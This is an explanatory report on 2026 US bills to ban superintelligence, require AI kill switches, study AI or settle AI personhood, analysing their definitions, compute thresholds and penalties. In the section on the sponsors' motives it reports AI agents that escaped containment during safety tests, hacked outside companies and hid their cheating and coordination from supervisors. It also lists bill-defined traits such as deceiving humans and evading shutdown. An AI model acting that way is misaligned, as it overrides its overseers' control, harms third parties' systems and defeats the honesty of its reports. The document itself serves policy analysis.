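# Bills to ban AI research, shut down AI systems, study them or give them civil rights

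## Four kinds of bill and the terms they use

Most American legislation on artificial intelligence deals with particular uses of the technology, such as faked intimate images, robocalls and software that screens job applicants. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI-related laws in 38 states during the 2025 sessions, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A much smaller set of proposals concerns the AI systems themselves. Some lawmakers want to ban companies from building AI above a certain level of ability. Others want to let the government order a running system shut down, or to set up a body to study existing systems and report back. Some legal writers argue that AI systems should be able to hold rights, such as the right to own property or sue in court, but not the right to vote or stand for office.

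The four kinds of bill differ in more than how strict they are. A ban applies before a system exists, so its drafters have to describe something nobody has built. A shutdown order applies to a product that people already use, and some of them may depend on it. A task force changes nothing for the companies it studies, at least until a legislature acts on its report. A rights bill would change a system's standing in court without shutting it down. Congress could pass more than one kind of bill, such as a ban and a task force. Rights and shutdown orders would be harder to combine, because a system able to sue could presumably challenge the order against it.

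### An example of each

The most prominent proposal to stop companies from building advanced AI is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled on 23 September 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it combines a permanent ban on "superintelligence" with a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, lists the bills as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and reports that both were in committee after the November elections.

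The main bill on systems already running is the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office, the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown where a system can cause catastrophic harm. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that in late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and Lieu was pressing for a vote before the Congress ended.

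Study bills, which get less attention, would either convene a panel or pay for research. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list, includes the Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act (H.R. 1734 and S. 2117), which would create a task force on AI in financial services. In February 2026 the bill was still at the first stage, "introduced", and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. A legislature can also study AI without passing a statute. In the previous Congress, the House ran a task force of 24 members from 20 committees, which produced 66 key findings and 89 recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Lieu, Obernolte Roll Out Legislative Package to Shape US AI Policy*. Among the bills that would pay for research, the Office of Congressman Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* describes grants and a programme at the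 National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to find ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation in AI systems.

No American legislature appears to have taken up a bill that would give AI systems rights. The bills on the subject would instead deny them legal status. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where legislators have introduced such bills since 2022, including Ohio, whose House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient. In Europe, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution in 2017 that invited the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Teachers also set AI rights as a drafting or debating exercise, and scholars discuss the idea, including some who don't favour it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories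 of Personhood*, a critical appraisal, Ehrett (2026) nonetheless sees signs that some form of personhood for AI will eventually win political recognition, partly because law develops by analogy and already gives rights to business corporations.

The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and several colleagues reintroduced on 2 December 2025, would protect the civil rights of people affected by algorithms and would give no rights to AI systems. The Office of Congresswoman Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025) presents the bill as a way to stop companies using biased algorithms in critical decisions about Americans' lives, and MeriTalk lists hiring, healthcare, criminal justice and insurance among those decisions. A company would have to evaluate a system for possible harm before releasing it, bring in an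 independent auditor if harm was plausible, and check the system again every year. A person could appeal against an AI's decision and, according to Steptoe, sue over a violation. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) lists the Senate version, S. 3308, as still pending in the Commerce Committee in September 2026.

### Four terms

A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of task. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can draft a contract, write code and explain a blood test, whereas a chess engine can only play chess. The federal bills use different terms. Sanders and Casar would pause "advanced" AI, and the Kill Switch Act applies to "covered technology", which Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains in terms of the cost of the computing behind it. Neither bill would cover a small general-purpose model.

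Artificial superintelligence is harder to define, and the definition affects which systems a ban would cover. Roll Call explains that the term usually means a theoretical AI that surpasses both today's models and "artificial general intelligence", itself a theoretical AI equal to human reasoning. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, uses a broader definition. It includes any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, so an AI that only equals human performance would count. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported the test as exceeding human ability, which would make the ban noticeably narrower.

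Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers perform to train a model. Drafters like to use it as a threshold because a company can calculate it before the model exists, and nobody has to agree on a test of intelligence. According to Landes, the Sanders and Casar pause would apply above 10^25 operations. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's widely used H100, would take about 317 years to perform that many, while ten thousand running nonstop would take less than twelve days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) gives a threshold ten times higher, 10^26, for Utah's HB 286 and the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which would both impose reporting duties on developers.

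The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars instead of operations, at more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. Neither kind of threshold measures what a model can do. If computing keeps getting cheaper, more developers will cross a threshold set in operations, while larger and larger models will stay under one set in dollars.

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Human beings and corporations both qualify, so personhood in this sense doesn't depend on consciousness. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* notes that the American legal definition of a "person" has changed over time, and some legislators worry about how far it could be extended. A Missouri bill, as summarized in BillTrack50's *MO HB2286* (2026), would forbid governmental bodies in the state to grant legal personhood to AI, bodies of water, land, plants,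 animals, weather or astronomical objects. The law can also grant some rights without others. A corporation can own property, make contracts and go to court, but it can't vote, and proposals to give AI civil rights without the vote would make much the same distinction.

### From introduction to signature

A bill in Congress begins when a member introduces it. It receives a number, with H.R. for the House and S. for the Senate, and goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text in a session called a markup, and vote to send it to the full chamber. If that chamber passes the bill, it goes through the same steps in the other. Both chambers must agree on identical wording before the president signs or vetoes it, and overturning a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. States mostly follow the same process, with a governor in place of the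 president. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page shows the stages from introduction to the governor's desk as nine boxes, and the first two were ticked in April 2026.

Members of Congress introduce more than ten thousand bills in each two-year Congress, and a few hundred become law. Most of the rest die in committee, usually without a vote, because a chair can stop a bill by never scheduling a hearing. Many sponsors know this and introduce bills mainly to take a public position or to have a text ready when the politics change.

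A bill that clears committee may still not pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a package that was split up because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The parts that went to the House Science Committee cleared it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In Utah, HB 286 cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader to oppose it.

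The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. A sponsor who still wants it has to reintroduce it under a new number and start over. This has already happened to the Markey bill, whose 2024 version stalled in committee and expired with the 118th Congress. The ban bill and the Kill Switch Act will also lapse unless Congress acts very quickly in December.

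Their sponsors will at least return to a friendlier Congress. From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Lieu will hold the party's fourth-ranking House post. But it normally takes 60 senators to end debate and force a vote, and neither majority reaches the two thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump, who has resisted calls for more federal oversight of AI.

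### Five questions for any bill

Whom a bill binds is a better guide to what it would do than its title or its sponsors' speeches. Sanders and Casar's bill would forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence. The Kill Switch Act would cover a company that offers its system to others only if the system meets a training-cost test and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. This excludes universities and companies that give their models away.

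A bill's trigger can be an act (such as starting a training run above a certain size), an ability that the system turns out to have, or an event. According to Anadolu Agency, the triggering events in the Kill Switch Act include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down and unintended AI conduct that causes ten deaths. Abilities are probably the hardest to prove, because a developer and a regulator can run different tests and get different results.

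The ban bill relies for enforcement on a department that doesn't yet exist, while the Kill Switch Act relies on an existing one. Markey's bill would let individuals sue. A task force usually has nothing to enforce.

A hospital or a small software firm will care most about what stays lawful. Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs, but a firm would have to check whether the bill's definitions cover its own product.

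The last question is whether a bill's effects can be undone. Congress can repeal any statute it passes, but it can't always reverse what people did under it. After an order under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that define the model, so it could restart the system later. Sanders and Casar would have their new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which nobody could then restart. Rights might be the hardest to withdraw. Once an AI system owned property and had signed contracts, a repeal would have to settle who took the property and who paid the debts. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that each law denying AI personhood closes the question permanently, though a later legislature could legally repeal those laws too.

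## What the ban bills before Congress would prohibit

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, and outlaw any system that shows one of a list of warning traits. Each prohibition has its own criteria, so a model not covered by one could still be covered by another. Sanders and Casar announced the bill with a short summary on 3 September 2026 and introduced the full text on 23 September. The summary and the full text describe superintelligence differently. In March, Sanders had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop companies from building AI data centres.

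### Two definitions of superintelligence

The "match or exceed" test comes from the 3 September summary, in which Sanders and Casar applied it across "a broad range of domains or tasks" and included any system that somebody could easily modify to pass it. Their 23 September release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrowed the test to systems that exceed human performance across "most domains". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports much the same test from the bill itself, as beating human performance in most domains or tasks. Congress would vote on the bill, not the summary, so the narrower wording matters for now, though a committee could restore the broader wording in a markup.

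The earlier wording came close to the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence, which another U.S. Senate bill, S. 2604, defines as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence". If Sanders and Casar had kept that wording, their bill would have banned artificial general intelligence while calling it superintelligence.

The later wording excludes systems that only match human performance, and "most domains" is a stricter requirement than "a broad range". Twenty fields might well be a broad range, but whether they are most domains depends on how many domains there are, and there is no agreed list. Tasks are even harder to count, since a lawyer can split almost any task into smaller ones.

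The table shows how each wording would apply to some hypothetical systems. It covers only the definition of superintelligence, so a system that meets neither wording could still fall under the bill's other prohibitions.

| Imagined system | 3 September wording | 23 September wording |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine that beats every human and does nothing else | Outside | Outside |
| Chatbot that equals a competent adult at writing, exams and short programming tasks, but fails at long projects | Arguably inside | Probably outside |
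| Model that equals professionals at nearly all desk work and beats them at none | Inside | Outside |
| Model below that level, which an outsider could cheaply retrain to reach it | Inside, because modification is easy | Outside |
| Model that beats professionals at most desk work | Inside | Probably inside |
| Biology model that can design a dangerous virus but can't act on its own | Doubtful | Doubtful |

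Neither definition specifies whose performance counts as human. A model may write better than the average adult but worse than a good novelist. If the standard is the average adult, some current models could exceed it in many subjects, and they seem close to meeting even the narrower definition. If the standard is the best specialist in each field, they could exceed it in far fewer subjects.

The last row of the table depends on a second, alternative test, which is about danger rather than general intelligence. In Stan's account of the text, a system also counts as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A narrow system could qualify in principle, but one that only designs a virus arguably wouldn't, because people would have to make and release it. The September summary counted "undermining" the US government as disempowerment, which could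 cover a good propaganda tool. The later release mentions only overthrowing the government.

### Traits that could lead to superintelligence

The ban on warning traits covers systems well short of superintelligence. The bill calls such a trait a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" and defines it as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026). The bill lists six, the first being the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call reports three more, which are helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system modifying its own functions. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from Hong Kong's HK01, adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, which probably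 completes the list.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and a company that used one only inside its own offices would count as deploying it. Reason, Roll Call and HK01 all describe an outright ban on systems with the traits. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for, but Casar's statement in the September release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities better fits a ban.

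Some of these traits are hard to keep out of a useful general-purpose model. A model that can write a convincing spy novel or bluff at poker has some ability to deceive people. One that can find a bank's security holes with the bank's permission could also find them for a thief. Drafters could narrow the ban to what a model does unprompted, or to abilities above some measured level. Either change would keep far more ordinary software legal.

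The trait of automating research comes closest to describing systems already in use. In their September release, the sponsors wrote that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen accepts this claim and concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading laboratories already have. He also cites an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen concedes that lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating, but the bill does not qualify "automate" in this way.

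A court wouldn't treat a press release as a definition, and it might read automating "the process" of research as doing the whole job, from choosing the question to judging the result. The ban would then not cover a model that writes code for human researchers, but given the penalties, a company would be taking a big risk by relying on this reading. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. This is presumably true of the weaker ones but much less certain for the strongest.

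The ban on possession also conflicts with another part of the plan. Sanders and Casar want their department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Removing a capability means retraining the model, which a company can't do without possessing it. The ban would need a time-limited exception for this. Otherwise, a company that reported a banned trait in its own model would be confessing to an offence.

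### The pause above 10^25 operations

The pause has much the clearest trigger, the threshold of 10^25 training operations, and it would start at once, according to Stan.

An engineer can estimate a model's total from its size and the length of its training text. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computers perform roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. They perform about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a standard approximation:

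training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24, operations, which is just under the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would take 1.8 × 10^25 operations, and the pause would apply. For 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

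A developer can stay below the limit in several ways. The company with the 200-billion-parameter model could train it on 8 trillion tokens instead, which takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations, but the model would be somewhat weaker. It could also use a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so only the parameters in that part add to the total. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion for each token would take about 4.5 × 10^24 operations on 15 trillion tokens, half as many as the 100-billion-parameter model above.

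The formula is approximate because it leaves out some of the work of relating the tokens in a long document to one another, so a company whose estimate was 9 × 10^24 operations would want an exact count. A regulator would also have to decide what to count. Developers usually train a model further after the first long run, on worked examples or by rewarding good answers, and they may use a large model to write the training text for a small one. If each stage counted separately, a company could train the same model in two stages of 6 × 10^24 operations and claim that both were legal.

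The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the same number but imposes much milder rules. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its developer may continue training it but must test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, but none of its bans limits how capable a model may be.

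The pause has no end date. Stan reports that it would last until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, and the sponsors' September summary also requires a process for reviewing models. The president would partly control the length of the pause, because he or she would appoint the department's secretary, according to HK01. A president who opposed the whole law could prolong the pause, its most drastic part, by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted to end the pause might declare the department fully staffed when it had only a few employees. A fixed deadline, or a certificate that a court could review, would reduce that discretion.

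Even a president willing to set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence would need time to do it. The newest cabinet department, Homeland Security, took over most of its functions in March 2003, a little over three months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies and their staff. The AI department would have to recruit many of its people from the companies it regulated, or compete with them on pay.

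### Charters and approvals

After the pause, companies would work under a licensing system. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, Stan reports. According to Roll Call, the company would have to submit a plan before developing a new system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would have an advisory board of AI experts and would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their existence. Tom's Guide reports that the department could also inspect powerful models before release and order dangerous ones disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

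The plan matters because it lets a regulator refuse a training run before the company has spent the money. If the regulator first sees a finished model, blocking it means telling the company to write off its investment, which the company has every reason to fight. But to judge a plan, the regulator would have to predict what the run will produce, and developers themselves can't do that reliably.

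A charter gives the department power over the whole company. Banks already work this way, and one that loses its charter can't go on as a bank. Sanders and Casar would use the same power in what they call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets linked to a violation, according to Tom's Guide. A court might well hesitate to dissolve a company the size of Google over a single model, because AI is only one of its many businesses.

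### Twenty years in prison for a vague crime

The prison terms, of up to 20 years, would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals outside any company, Tom's Guide reports. Employees who don't make decisions would face a ten-year ban from the industry, according to HK01. If both accounts are right, a hobbyist who recklessly kept a model with a banned trait on a home computer could go to prison, while a junior engineer who helped a company build the same model could only be banned from the industry.

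Sanders and Casar compare the bill's 20-year penalty with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law does set a maximum of 20 years for taking part in a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, but a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant acted willfully or knowingly. Under the ban bill, recklessness would be enough, according to Reason. In criminal law, recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, even without wanting or expecting the result.

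Due process requires a criminal law to tell ordinary people what it forbids and to give prosecutors enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts strike down laws that are too vague to do this. A defence lawyer would object that the ban on superintelligence does neither, because it defines the crime by the outcome of the research. A developer chooses the data, size and method before a training run but finds out what the model can do by testing it afterwards, and users sometimes discover abilities that the testers missed. The same decision to train a model could be lawful or criminal depending on the results of later tests and on whose tests the jury believed.

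The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). It struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and then guess how risky it was. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as substantial risk to what a defendant actually did. Prosecutors would argue that the ban bill is such a law, since a jury would be judging a real model. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence weakens that argument, because jurors would have to imagine a future system and judge whether the model is a step towards it.

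The sponsors could argue that the compute threshold and the list of traits supply the precision that the general definition lacks. They would be right about the pause, because a company can calculate its total before it starts and a jury can check the arithmetic. But the threshold applies only to the pause. Staying at 9 × 10^24 operations would be no defence for a developer whose system turned out to meet the definition of superintelligence or show a banned trait.

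The listed traits define the ban more clearly, at least where a test exists. Testers can tell a model to shut down and see whether it interferes, and jurors can understand the result. The phrase "greatly accelerate" is less clear, and the list also helps less if its six traits are only examples and prosecutors can add others that "could lead to" superintelligence. The recklessness standard gives developers some protection, since the Supreme Court has accepted that requiring a guilty state of mind can make a vague law fairer. Someone who had no idea that a model might have a banned ability wouldn't be reckless. But the people who run safety tests are the most likely to know of the risk, so a court that read the rule carelessly could punish companies for testing their models.

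The bill would be much easier to defend if it punished companies only for ignoring a finding by the department. The department could test a model, notify the company that the model had a banned trait and set a deadline for removing it. Nobody prosecuted could then claim not to have known about the trait, and Sanders and Casar could keep the 20-year maximum.

The department might also write rules that clarify the definitions. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026) argues that Congress can no longer rely on agencies to do this. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Aspen Digital goes a little too far, because Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term by writing that power into the law. If it doesn't, judges will decide for themselves what superintelligence means.

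### A moratorium on data centres

Sanders's March bill would restrict physical data centres, so it doesn't need to define intelligence. He introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, and it went to the Commerce Committee on 25 March. The moratorium would cover the "construction or upgrading" of all new AI data centre projects, according to the clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. It would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ends it.

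According to Converge Digest's *Sanders AOC introduce bill seeking moratorium on AI data centers*, that legislation would have to ensure that AI meets standards of safety and effectiveness, protect workers from losing their jobs to it, and prevent it from raising electricity costs or harming local communities and the environment. The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections.

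These conditions are more of a political programme than a legal test, since a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. The requirement of an express ending is still useful, because nobody could claim that a weak AI law that didn't mention data centres had lifted the moratorium by implication.

An inspector can see a building site far more easily than a training run, but the moratorium is less precise than the pause. The same kind of building can hold computers that train a frontier model, answer questions for a hospital or store family photographs, so the moratorium's scope would depend heavily on what counts as an "AI" data centre. Existing sites could keep running, and a developer could use them to train a model with well over 10^25 operations. At first, the moratorium would therefore stop companies waiting for somewhere to put their chips, while the pause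 would stop those that already have them.

Voters have shown more interest in restrictions of this second kind. Landes reports that about 45 data-centre measures were on local ballots in November 2026 and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. The main complaints were about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence of whether those voters would support a ban on superintelligence.

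### Why the sponsors want a ban

Sanders relied largely on statements by AI executives to support the data-centre bill. The findings in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quote Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". They also cite a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites a 2023 letter in which more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked for a pause of at least six months, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories refused.

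The same release cites Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as favouring a slowdown. Both made their support conditional on other countries slowing down too, and Hassabis wanted other companies to do so as well. A moratorium that applied only in the United States wouldn't meet that condition, so their statements support the bill less than the release suggests. They are stronger support for the international agreements that Sanders now wants alongside a domestic ban.

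By September the sponsors could point to several incidents. In July more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI later said the agents had also got into four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from other companies' test environments and entered the real systems of three organizations. A Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

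These incidents are direct evidence for the bill's rule against systems that make unauthorized cyberattacks, because the systems involved made such attacks. They are weaker evidence for the permanent ban, since none of the systems needed to be a superintelligence to do the damage. The pause wouldn't have prevented the incidents if it had begun that month, because the companies had already trained the models and were testing them. The sponsors argue that companies that can't contain these models shouldn't build stronger ones, and the incidents are fair evidence for that argument.

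*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, also cites the companies' earlier promises. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if a system exceeded their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office claims that none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour these commitments. Casar argued more broadly against relying on such promises, telling reporters that no other industry sets its own tolerance for risk.

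### Reception in Washington

A few employees of the companies the bill would restrain endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

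Other people who worry about superintelligence did not fully back the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that he preferred "a more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders answers that the United States can negotiate one, as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on a worldwide ban, with export controls as part of the effort, but the American ban would not depend on other countries agreeing.

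President Trump holds nearly the opposite position. On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. His administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a June executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

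Congress also had less restrictive bills before it. On the day Sanders announced his bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reports that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines for organizations that use AI agents. Later in September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov.

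The Democrats' victory in November revived interest in the ban, but it is still in committee. The day after the victory, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the House sponsors, called on her party to make a pause on advanced AI its first priority when the new Congress opens, HK01 reports. Few Democrats have publicly committed to anything this sweeping. Republican support might come from the populist right. Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, already both oppose data centres, according to Axios.

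In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs still better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but according to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

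## What a ban on AI research would probably do

If Congress passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the pause would probably change companies' behaviour before the other bans did, because its threshold of 10^25 operations is hard to dispute. Companies could argue for months about which models the other bans covered.

### What would stop and what would continue

A ban would first stop the next large training runs at a handful of American companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most other AI work would stay legal. A university could train a model with a hundredth of the permitted computing power, and safety researchers could keep studying existing models, provided the models had none of the banned traits.

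A ban on AI research would free computing capacity that companies could probably sell to customers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI pauses, assumes that a leading company at full speed puts half its computing into making models more capable, 5 per cent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. The real shares may differ, but a pause would clearly free a lot of capacity. Demand for tokens also seems to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Investors would lose the prospect of better models but keep much of the income from the current ones.

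The staff's response is harder to predict. Some would move to products or safety work, and some would leave the country. Others would try to get more out of a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations, which would be the best run anyone could legally do. A limit on computing therefore gives talented researchers a strong reason to work on efficiency, and their progress would make the limit less effective.

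### Where stem-cell researchers went after 2001

The best evidence on displacement comes from biology. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private, state or local money for newer lines, but had to keep that work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for.

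*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by counting the later papers that cited 16 core papers on embryonic stem cells, separating American work from foreign work. It did the same for 51 core papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. That field also began with an American breakthrough in 1998, but Bush's policy didn't affect it. If the American share of later papers fell for stem cells but not for RNA interference, the policy was the likely cause.

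American stem-cell research output fell about 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, relative to foreign output and to the trend in RNA interference. The shortfall was 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer statistically distinguish it from zero. The 25 leading research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but other American institutions recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 but not afterwards. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State money came too late to explain much of the recovery, since New Jersey, the first state to pay out research grants, did so only in December 2005.

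The estimated size of the effect depends on which research is used for comparison. Compared with research on adult and animal stem cells, the American decline in embryonic stem cell research is clear only in 2002 and 2003. Furman and colleagues distrust this comparison because scientists could easily switch from embryonic cells to the other kinds. If many did, research was also displaced to those other kinds of cells.

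People have drawn opposite lessons from the episode. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2012), a think tank that now opposes the Sanders and Casar bill, cited the study as evidence that cutting federal funding reduces research. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the restriction had increased stem-cell funding worldwide by mobilizing states, industry and philanthropists. The study partly supports both views, since the early loss was large but well-connected scientists had found ways around the policy within about three years.

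A ban on AI research would be harder to work around than Bush's stem-cell policy. Bush withheld federal money from work that remained legal, whereas Sanders and Casar would outlaw the work, so private donors could not keep it going. Frontier AI is already privately funded. Stem-cell scientists could also continue in a separate laboratory down the corridor, while a frontier training run needs thousands of chips. The stem-cell figures therefore probably understate how far American frontier training would fall and overstate how well it would recover at home. Researchers' main options would be to move abroad or work with foreign teams.

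### Finding an illegal training run

To enforce a limit on training, a government has to know where the AI chips are. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a system in which governments would move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and check that nobody was using any chips for a forbidden training run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group concerned with extreme risks from AI.

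New chips are the easiest to track, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find, and smuggled ones may leave no records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would use export controls and licences, or limits in the hardware, to stop very large clusters from running without authorization. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary doesn't mention tracking chips.

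A company would struggle to hide a run on ten thousand chips in the United States, because the site would draw a great deal of electricity and many employees would know about it. Barnett adds that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so people might notice if a secret programme recruited them. Smaller runs are easier to hide. A thousand H100 chips at their rated speed would take about 116 days to perform 10^25 operations, and longer in practice, because training runs never reach the rated speed. A developer might also split a run between several clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. Governments could respond by lowering the permitted size of a cluster, but they would then have to inspect many more ordinary businesses.

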